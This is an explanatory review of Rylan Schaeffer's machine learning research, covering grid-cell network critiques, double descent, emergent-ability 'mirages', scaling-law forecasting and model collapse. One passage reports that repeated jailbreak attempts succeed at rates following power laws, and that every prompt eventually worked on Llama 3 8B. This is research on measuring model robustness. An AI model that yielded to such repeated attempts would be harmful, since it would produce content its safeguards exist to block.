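# Rylan Schaeffer's research and public critiques of machine learning claims

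## Schaeffer's background and early work on grid cells and double descent

Rylan Schaeffer is a machine learning researcher and a PhD student in computer science at Stanford University. He is best known for a 2023 paper on the "emergent abilities" of language models, which he and his co-authors traced to the way researchers score the models. Much of his other work also reruns or re-derives a well-known claim and reports where it fails. The member page of Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR), the group that Sanmi Koyejo leads, lists earlier work at Google, Meta, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard, University College London and UC Davis. By October 2026 his public profile described him as on leave from Stanford. Schaeffer worked on neuroscience before language models, and the older entries in the publications list on his website include a 2020 analysis of networks trained on a decision task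 for mice and a 2021 model of memory formation in the amygdala.

Several terms recur throughout his work. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen by the researcher rather than learned from the data, such as the size of the model. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and a metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score.

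Machine learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences such as NeurIPS, one of the largest. Authors submit papers by a deadline, a few volunteers review and score each one, the authors respond to the reviews, and a senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. Reviewers rarely rerun experiments, and nobody routinely re-examines a paper after it is accepted.

### Grid cells and path integration

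A grid cell is a brain cell that fires when an animal is at any of the points of a regular triangular lattice. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire at one or several scattered locations. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and a rodent has only a handful of them. Cells in one module share a lattice spacing and orientation, but their lattices are shifted relative to one another. Spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

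Most researchers think grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. In their review of the theory, *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) call the behavioural evidence "specific and strong". In the most precise experiment they cite, removing one type of receptor disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact.

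Schaeffer disputed a stronger claim, that grid cells appear by themselves when someone trains an artificial network to path integrate. Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2018 that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher, Mel and colleagues gave a mathematical account of why the patterns form in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). Nayebi and colleagues reported in 2021 that such networks predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. If these results held, researchers could learn what a brain circuit is for by training networks on candidate tasks and seeing which task produces cells like those in the circuit.

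### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how likely a network that learns to path integrate is to have grid cells. Their networks received a starting position and a stream of velocities from a simulated walk in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to output the current position.

The researcher chooses the form of that output, and most of the dispute is about this choice. The simplest target is a pair of coordinates. Another is a population of artificial place cells, each with a bump of activity centred on its own spot. The bump can be a plain Gaussian, or a narrow Gaussian minus a wider one, which leaves a dip around the peak (a "center-surround" shape). A variant called the difference of softmaxes rescales the narrow and wide Gaussians so that each adds up to one across the population, then subtracts.

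Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the target, loss, dropout (randomly silencing units during training), weight penalties and random seeds across four network architectures, four activation functions and three optimizers. A network counted as path integrating if its position error stayed under 10 cm, and most passed. The test for grid cells was lenient, requiring only one hidden unit with a high enough score for six-fold symmetry. Even so, they reported that fewer than 10% of the networks that could path integrate had any possible grid-like unit.

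That percentage depends on which settings one chooses to sweep, because there is no natural population of networks to sample from. The sweep concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, which probably raised the figure. The pattern of successes is better evidence than the percentage. In the basic setup, the difference of softmaxes produced grid cells, while coordinates, polar coordinates and Gaussian bumps never did.

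The group also found that the earlier papers described subtracting two Gaussians of equal height, while their code used softmaxes. Subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one of equal height gives zero at the centre and negative values everywhere else, so there is no bump. Softmax rescaling makes the narrow Gaussian taller, by a factor of about four when the wide one is twice as wide. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the equal-height version, no grids formed. They then searched other height ratios densely, and one of 1,086 runs, with a ratio of about 3.57, beat the softmax networks' grid scores. Two further runs with the same settings but different random seeds failed.

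Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, shows why. Training on these targets favours whichever wave has the most power in the targets' correlations. For a Gaussian bump of width σ, the power at frequency k falls off as exp(−k²σ²), so it is greatest at k = 0, which is a flat, unrepeating pattern. Subtracting the surround removes power near zero and moves the peak to a ring of non-zero frequencies, so the favoured pattern repeats across space. Requiring activity to stay non-negative then favours three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a triangular lattice. Sorscher and colleagues had already worked out most of this, but Schaeffer's group drew a different conclusion from it, that the lattice was in the targets before training began.

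Further results fit that reading:

- Networks nearly always learned one module, where the brain has several.
- The spacing of the lattice followed the width that the programmer had given the artificial place cells, so the model could not predict it.
- When the group made the place cells more realistic, with several fields per cell and a mixture of widths, the networks path integrated as well as before and the grids disappeared.

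Nayebi and colleagues had used linear regression to predict mouse recordings from network activity, and their networks did well despite lacking several basic properties of grid cells. To explain this, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete conjectured that some networks scored well because their activity varied along more independent dimensions, which gave the regression more signals to combine. They found the expected correlation between dimensionality and score across architectures, but called it preliminary. Two other groups found a similar relationship in macaque vision and human hearing.

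### The reply and the rejoinders

The criticised group makes its case most fully in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023), which went online in October 2022. The group is more open there about the targets than the phrase "emerge in a generic network" suggests. It trained three different architectures. Broad place cells with no surround produced square grids in all three, adding a surround produced irregular patterns, and adding both a surround and non-negative activity produced hexagonal grids. One of the architectures did not path integrate, which gives the critics some support.

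Sorscher and colleagues responded to *No Free Lunch* in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. According to the critics' own account, which quotes the response in places (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*), Sorscher and colleagues took the critique as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning. They argued that the failures were unsurprising because the unified theory already predicted when grids would and would not appear. They also released code in which Gaussian targets did produce lattices, and showed that grids survived changes in the place cells' width.

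In its rejoinder, the group said it objected to researchers choosing an unlikely target because it produced grids and then presenting the result as being about path integration. It denied ever objecting to tuning itself, which every deep network needs. The group also said the *Neuron* paper left the special targets out of its highlights, summary and introduction. That criticism is fair for the highlights and summary, although the "In brief" box on the same front page names center-surround outputs as essential.

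The rejoinder is convincing about the Gaussian code. The lattices that code produced were square, and they came from a more complicated architecture with 50% dropout. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or switched the optimizer, the lattices disappeared and path integration did not get worse.

The dispute over width is less clear. In his summary of the 2022 paper, Schaeffer had said that 12 cm works well while 11 and 13 cm do not. The reply reported grids across that range, but in networks of 4,096 units rather than the original 1,024. Schaeffer's group reran its sweep from 8 to 20 cm at the larger size and again found that the results were highly sensitive to width. Both sides could be right if larger networks form grids within a centimetre of 12 cm but not further away.

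A companion paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), used recordings from real brains to examine two properties the theory requires of its targets. One is translation invariance, which means that the correlation between activity at two places depends only on the separation between them. In 320 recording sessions of place cells, the correlations departed from this rule far more than those of artificial place cells did (p = 4.72 × 10⁻⁵ on one measure and 1.44 × 10⁻⁸⁷ on another). These tiny p-values mean less than they appear to, because real recordings will nearly always differ detectably from a clean simulation. More importantly, the leading patterns in the real correlations were not periodic, and the theory needs periodic patterns to produce a lattice.

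The other requirement, a dip around each bump, does not appear in place cells' firing, and it did not appear in the published recordings of voltage inside the cells that the group collected. Sorscher and colleagues had also suggested that the target might be only the part of a place cell's input that comes from grid cells, but Schaeffer's group knew of no data that could test this.

Looking back in 2026, Dorrell and Whittington find the fine-tuning point interesting but "clearly not fatal", because the brain could use the parameters that work. The dip worries them much more, because the mathematics depends on it and there is no evidence for it in place cells. They also report later studies in which the networks seem to path integrate using band-like cells and can do so without their grid cells, which fits poorly with the original account.

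But they give path integration a role that the critics had played down. Networks trained on the center-surround targets alone produce hexagonal lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart, which brains do not show. Adding path integration aligns the lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that path integration alone is not enough, but their description of the unified theory as one in which targets produce grid-like tuning "without regard to path integration" omits its role in aligning the lattices.

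### A model without position targets

In the NeurIPS 2023 paper *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues proposed what to add if path integration alone is insufficient to produce grid cells. They dropped the position targets and gave the network only velocities. Each velocity determines the weight matrix that moves the network's internal code from one step to the next. The network's activity must be non-negative and have a constant norm. For each training batch, the group shuffled one sequence of velocities in many ways, producing different paths that end at the same point.

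Four penalties then shape the code:

- **Separation** pushes apart the codes of places that lie further apart than a set distance, and its pressure fades once two codes are distinct enough.
- **Path invariance** pulls together the codes for one place reached by different routes.
- **Capacity** squeezes all the codes into a small region, which leaves room for more places.
- **Conformal isometry** asks that a small step change the code by the same amount whatever its direction.

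Networks trained this way developed three modules of grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington explain why several modules could form here and not in the earlier models. Most earlier losses keep rewarding a network for separating places it already tells apart, which one module does well. A fading penalty shifts training toward places the network still confuses, which combinations of modules are good at separating. They know of only two models in which the best solution has several modules of properly shifted lattices, Schaeffer's and their own. The fading penalty comes from their model, so they have a stake in the comparison.

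The *No Free Lunch* question also applies to this model. Researchers must set its four penalty weights and two length scales, and the formulas for separation and invariance depend on which points on the paths are near each other, so position still enters training as distances. However, those distances contain no lattice, and the group chose each penalty based on known merits of the grid code as a code. Fiete and others had argued for those merits well before anyone trained a network to path integrate in this way. The model is therefore much less circular than one trained on a target with a ring in its spectrum, though it too was designed after the answer was known.

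### Double descent

In March 2023, between the two rounds on grid cells, Schaeffer and seven co-authors released *Double Descent Demystified*. In double descent, a model's test error (its error on data it did not train on) falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the number of parameters grows relative to the data. The peak comes near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. Older textbooks led people to expect only the first fall and the rise. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) credits Belkin and colleagues with bringing the effect to modern attention in 2019, and traces it back to about three decades before that.

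Schaeffer's paper was more an explanation than a refutation, and it used only linear regression and the singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of data into independent directions. The N training examples, each with D features, are the rows of a matrix X, so a linear model has D parameters. If β* is the best linear rule available, the training answers are y = Xβ* + E, where E lists what that rule leaves unexplained in each example.

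The decomposition writes X as a sum of pieces σ_r u_r v_rᵀ, one for each direction r. Fitting the regression amounts to inverting X, and inversion turns every σ_r into 1/σ_r. When the fitted model meets a new input x_test, its error therefore contains the sum

Σ_r (1/σ_r)(x_test·v_r)(u_r·E)

Here v_r is a direction in feature space, and the singular value σ_r measures how much the training inputs vary along it. The product x_test·v_r is the new input's component in that direction. The vector u_r describes how the training examples are spread along the same direction, so u_r·E measures how much the unexplained part of the answers happens to align with that spread. With more parameters than examples, the error has a second part from directions the training data never covered, but this part stays bounded and does not cause the peak.

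A single term shows how the peak arises. Suppose x_test·v_r is 0.5 and u_r·E is 0.1. If the training data vary less in one direction, so that σ_r is 0.01 instead of 1, the term rises from 0.05 to 5. The usual measure of test error squares this term, so its contribution rises from 0.0025 to 25, a factor of 10,000.

Very small singular values occur mainly when the number of parameters matches the number of examples. With few examples, each new one points mostly in a direction the others don't cover. Once there are nearly as many examples as dimensions, a new one has only a small component in a new direction, so the data barely vary along it. Further examples add variation along these directions. For 100 examples with independent features of unit variance, the smallest non-zero singular value is about 5 with 25 features, about 10 with 400, and on the order of 0.1 with exactly 100.

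Each term is a product, so the error is large only when σ_r is small, the test input extends along the corresponding direction, and the unexplained error lines up with that direction. The peak disappears if any of these conditions is missing.

- If a linear rule fits the training answers perfectly, E is zero and so is every term.
- If test inputs have no component along the thin directions, the huge factor multiplies zero.
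- If one discards the small singular values, nothing is left to blow up. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, has a similar effect by replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ). With σ = 0.01 and λ = 0.01 that factor is about 1 where it had been 100, and the term in the example drops from 5 back to about 0.05.

The algebra fully explains double descent in linear regression. It is less certain how much it explains about deep networks, which learn their own features as they train and so have no fixed X to decompose. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that raw parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity for such models, and that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. The paper suggests that this is because of ordinary training practices, such as stopping early. In linear regression, at least, stopping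 early keeps the model from fully fitting the thin directions, which is another way to limit the effect of 1/σ_r.

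## Emergent abilities and predicting performance from scale

Large language models generally improve with more parameters, training data and computing power (compute). A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to those quantities. The best-established scaling laws predict a model's loss on text, which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. Scores on particular tasks improve less regularly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of tasks on which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

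OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, got almost no three-digit sums right until it reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even at 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later passed at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested. If useful abilities can appear this way, dangerous ones might too, so the claim mattered to people working on AI safety.

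Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring method explained the jumps. They noted that an all-or-nothing score can hide gradual progress, and on six tasks they found that the loss improved at model sizes where the scores were still flat. But they thought this was "at best an incomplete explanation", because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model doesn't give a long answer that could be partly right.

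### How a metric can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the suspicion about scoring into a general explanation and tested it. Koyejo credits Schaeffer with the idea, according to Quanta Magazine (2024). NeurIPS named the work an Outstanding Paper in 2023.

Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as a model grows. The probability p of getting any one token right is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. If a task needs L correct tokens in a row and errors are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1−p). (Errors are not really independent, as the authors acknowledge, so these are approximations.) For an answer of 10 tokens:

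| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three errors per answer and adds 11 percentage points to exact match, while going from 0.8 to 0.95 removes half as many errors and adds 49 points. A small test set makes the contrast look sharper. On 100 questions, the weakest model in the table will score zero about nine times in ten, so an observer may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

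Multiple-choice questions need a different argument, since the answer may be a single token. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The correct option's probability can therefore rise for a long time while the score stays at 0, and the score jumps to 1 as soon as that option becomes the most probable. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each option's predicted probability and its true value (1 if correct, 0 if not), changes continuously.

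### The tests

The group first tested GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, using the four models that OpenAI then offered, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy rose abruptly with model size when the answer had four or five digits. The group then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and the improvement looked gradual. With a larger test set, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

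The group next analyzed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. BIG-Bench's "emergence score" divides the range of a model family's results by the typical step from one size to the next, so a single large jump among small steps produces a high score. At most 5 of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact string match and the multiple-choice score described above. That percentage partly reflects how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. In a more direct test, the group kept the tasks and models fixed and switched from the multiple-choice score to the Brier score. The jumps that Google's LaMDA models had shown on some tasks then disappeared.

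Finally, the group deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. Autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, improved steadily with size when measured by average squared error. When the group instead counted the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed the same pattern when they had to get several images right in a row to score. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

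The paper is more careful than its title, allowing in its limitations section that language models may have emergent abilities and claiming only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". Schaeffer went further in public, telling Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper also acknowledges that the best metric depends on what people want. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one with a single wrong digit, so for that person the jump in exact match is real. The paper argues that such a jump can occur without a sudden change inside the model.

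### The replies

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and plotted their scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On four benchmarks (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in both languages), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold remained when the group also scored the two exams with continuous metrics. Before the threshold, the Brier score improved but never got better than 0.75, which a model can get by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25, so the early gains did not reflect any knowledge of the answers.

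This is a strong objection to the idea that a continuous metric makes performance predictable, because nobody could extrapolate the rise from the flat stretch before it. It is weaker evidence that abilities emerge sharply, because scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. The group also did not try continuous metrics on the mathematics problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain the flat stretch there.

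Researchers on both sides had usually treated one training run as typical of models of that size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds at each size, on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that failed and a cluster that succeeded. The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with size, but a plot of accuracy against size could jump or rise steadily depending on the seed. The clusters remained when the group replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

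The same thing happened on MMLU. The group scrambled the last attention layer and the output layer of a model with half a billion parameters, then retrained it from 80 seeds on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. The runs formed two clusters even when measured by loss. However, the clusters differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Those in the lower cluster had not, so they scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

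Of all the replies, this one most weakens the premise that performance per token changes smoothly with size. The premise may hold for the average over many training runs but fail for a single run, and developers of the largest models can't afford hundreds of runs. However, the odds of success change gradually with size, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' view better than the view that an ability appears at a fixed size.

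In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to how Schaeffer and his coauthors read their own plots. They find several edit-distance curves irregular, although the captions describe them as smooth. They also point out that the plot from the larger test sets has a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. A logarithmic axis is reasonable for checking whether accuracy follows p^L, but they are right that the jump does not "evaporate", as the caption says it does. In any case, the data could not have settled how smooth the curve is, because there were only four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the largest two.

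Their complaint about edit distance is also fair, because the metric measures progress toward the right string, which may not be progress in arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

Other objections in the survey are less convincing. Berti and colleagues think the cutoff of 100 on the emergence score is too strict and suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also count. But their example of an obvious jump, with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, scores 8.5, which is below even the lower cutoff. They also cite tasks on which scores jumped even though the metric gave partial credit. One is French–English translation, but it was scored with BLEU, a metric based on matching word sequences that the mirage paper classes as discontinuous.

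Later evidence in the survey is mixed. Gu and colleagues found abrupt transitions in the loss itself when they mixed made-up biographies into web text. Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell dispute how the debate defines emergence. They argue that the word, as physicists use it, means that a simpler internal mechanism has formed, which no benchmark curve can establish.

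### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A curve can be smooth and still be hard to predict, and Schaeffer's next paper on the subject conceded as much about the Brier score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation of accuracy step by step:

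1. Take the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it among all possible text.
2. Turn this into a plain probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options.
4. Award a point if the correct option has the largest share.

At each step they measured how strongly models' scores on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between log-likelihood and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting log-likelihood to probability did not change the rank correlation. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and scoring by accuracy lowered it further. The Brier score did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the listed options.

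The cause is how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct option and 0.6 to the other three combined. It answers correctly if those three get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets all 0.6, even though the correct option's probability is the same in both cases. These effects don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between wrong options changes the score only when one of them is about as probable as the correct option, or more so.

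A forecaster would therefore need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, so such predictions may be possible. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude, and the group left the forecasting to later work. The paper identifies a real obstacle but doesn't show how much removing it would improve forecasts.

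### Many attempts at many problems

Averaging over problems can also change the shape of a curve. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues let models try each mathematics or coding problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law, ak^(−b), in the number of attempts k. Hughes and colleagues, including Schaeffer, found the same pattern for repeated attempts at jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what it should refuse.

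In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why the average failure rate across problems falls as a power law in the number of attempts. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^k, which declines exponentially, much faster than a power law once k is large. Data on individual problems confirmed the exponential decline, so the power law had to come from averaging across problems.

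It comes from the problems with p near zero. A problem with p = 0.1 is almost certain to fall within 100 attempts. One with p = 0.001 still has a 90% chance of surviving them, and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. After k attempts, the remaining failures come mostly from problems with p below roughly 1/k. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each tenfold increase in k leaves about a tenth as many such problems. The average failure rate is then exactly

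∫₀¹ (1−p)^k dp = 1/(k+1)

which is a power law with exponent 1 for large k. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the exponent is b if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), and that under mild conditions no other kind of density will do.

This also explains why Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception, with jailbreaking success rising faster than any power law allows. Every prompt in the set worked on that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard prompts.

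The group used the result to forecast success at large k by fitting a distribution to the success rates of single attempts and calculating the forecast from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the aggregate curve. On real data the two methods agreed closely when they had all the samples, but that comparison doesn't show which is better with few. Extrapolation is also limited because a real benchmark has a finite number of problems. At some point only the hardest one or two are left, and from there the curve turns exponential again or goes flat.

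### Scaling laws for generated answers

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, combined repeated attempts with the older question of scale. They used Pythia, a family of open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Here models write out solutions, so there are no wrong options to track. One of the group's formulas relates the success rate at k attempts to training compute C:

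−log(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k)/C^α(k)

E₀ is the part that no amount of compute removes, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. Both depend on k, the number of attempts. On GSM8K, E₀ fell from about 2 with one attempt to roughly zero by 100 attempts, while α rose from 0.12 to 0.38 between one attempt and 10,000. The number of attempts allowed can therefore affect whether a benchmark seems to have a ceiling.

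A second formula replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and training tokens. The group proved that the compute formula follows from this one when developers split their compute optimally between parameters and tokens. A third formula uses the probability that the model assigns to a reference solution.

To test the formulas, the group hid the result of the model trained with the most compute and predicted it from models trained with less. The compute formula needed models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, at which point its relative error levelled off at around 10% for 1 and 100 attempts. For 10,000 attempts, it needed closer models and was less accurate. The reference-solution formula was far more stable. Its fitted values barely changed even when the group used only models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target, but it predicted no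 better overall. To use this formula before training a model, a developer would also have to forecast the probability that the model will give to the reference solutions, and that forecast could be wrong.

These results come from one family of fairly small models and cover only pretraining. Leaked test problems could also distort such curves, and Schaeffer has studied this contamination separately.

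Another paper from the same month, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025), supported a famous result. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla had given developers the rule of thumb that, for a fixed compute budget, they should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues noticed that the parameter counts in that work did not match the architectures listed beside them. The counts for all 50 models differed from those given by a standard formula, by as much as 15.2%. The best ratio stayed near 20 when they refitted the scaling law with the standard counts, and again when they used a formula adjusted to match the published ones.

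They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count, or exaggerating the differences between small and large models, made the ratio drift as budgets grew. This matters in practice because researchers disagree about whether to count embedding parameters, which store a vector for each token and make up a larger share of small models. The rule held up when the group reran the curve fitting, but they trained no new models to test it.

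## Model collapse and the transfer of image jailbreaks

Scaling laws assume a sufficient supply of training data. Much of that data comes from the web, where AI models now produce a growing share of the text and images. Model collapse is the degradation of generative models (those that produce text, images or other data) trained on the output of earlier ones.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the idea famous in 2024 with a paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They warned that indiscriminate training on generated content causes "irreversible defects" in later models. In their simplest example, one fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to n real data points, draws n new points from it, discards the old points and fits again. Every fit has some sampling error, which carries over into the next. They proved that the spread of the curve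 shrinks to zero, while its expected distance from the original grows without limit. In a 2023 version of the paper, they also fine-tuned (trained further) a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each successor on its predecessor's output. Later models produced text that the original would never have produced.

Alemohammad and colleagues reported a similar decline in image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023). They tried purely synthetic data, a fixed set of real images plus synthetic ones, and fresh real images in every generation. They concluded that a fixed real set "only delays the inevitable degradation".

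Both groups mostly discarded each generation's synthetic data once the next was ready. In the pure form of this regime, called replace, each model trains only on the previous model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the web doesn't work this way, because old pages stay up when new ones appear. They studied a regime called accumulate, in which each model trains on the original real data plus all the synthetic data generated so far.

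### Where π²/6 comes from

The group's theory uses a linear regression setup from Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, who had analysed the case where each new batch of data replaces the last. The first model learns from T real examples with d features, whose answers contain noise of variance σ². Its expected test error, excluding the noise that no model can predict, is σ²d/(T−d−1). The model then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and these form the next batch.

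Let e₁ be the error that the first batch's noise causes in the fitted weights, e₂ the error from the second batch's noise alone, and so on. Under replace, the second model is trained only on answers that contain e₁, so its error is e₁ + e₂, and the nth model's error is e₁ + … + eₙ. The terms are independent and equally large on average, so their expected squares add up, and the nth model's test error is n times the first model's.

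Under accumulate, the second model averages a batch with error e₁ and a batch with error e₁ + e₂, which gives e₁ + e₂/2. The third averages e₁, e₁ + e₂ and e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃, which gives e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. The ith batch makes up 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise enters with weight 1/i, and later generations preserve that weight. After squaring, the test error is the first value times

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

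This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many terms it has.

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe pointed out to the group an intermediate case in which the dataset grows as fast as under accumulate, but all of it comes from the newest model. The weights in the sum are then 1/i instead of 1/i², so the sum has no upper limit. The table gives the test error in each case as a multiple of the first model's.

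| Generation | Replace | Growing, all from newest model | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

So more data slows the damage, but the damage stays bounded only if the old data is kept. However, the last column never falls below 1, so in this setup a developer would do best to ignore the synthetic data and keep using the first model.

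### Experiments on text, molecules and faces

The group then trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The smallest model had a loss of 1.82 per token in the first generation. By the fourth, its loss was 2.39 when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data and 1.74 when the data accumulated. With replacement, the loss reached 2.91 by the tenth generation. The accumulating models trained on more data and for more steps, which probably explains why their loss fell. But data volume can't explain the whole gap, because a purely synthetic dataset of the same growing size gave a loss of 2.18.

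This is good evidence about what happens to small models over a few generations. In the group's table of losses, the runs that accumulated data stop at the fourth generation, which is early for a claim about a limit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment began with synthetic text.

The performance of a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules held roughly steady over eight generations when synthetic data was added to the existing data. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data instead, nearly all the damage came in the first generation trained on it, which doesn't match the steady growth in error that the regression predicts.

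The results on images of faces were less favourable. When new data replaced the old, the models ended up generating essentially one face. When data accumulated, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and glasses and other accessories disappeared from the generated faces. The model trained on accumulated data could still reconstruct glasses and hats from a photograph that contained them, so it had not forgotten them entirely. Gerstgrasser and colleagues wrote that accumulation "significantly slows" collapse here, which is more accurate than their abstract's general claim that it avoids collapse.

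### A fixed training budget

In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reran three settings from the *Nature* paper, this time with accumulation. For the bell curve, they proved that the expected variance settles at sin(x)/x times its original value, where x = π/√n and n is the number of points per generation. The expected loss of variance is about 16% with 10 points and about 1.6% with 100. When n is large, the expected squared error of the mean levels off at about π²/6 times its first value, the same limit as in the regression.

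Their second setting was kernel density estimation, which builds a curve by placing a small bump on every data point. Accumulation mostly kept the loss stable, although the simplest version can still diverge very slowly. In the third, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. The loss rose when new data replaced the old, and stayed bounded when the data accumulated.

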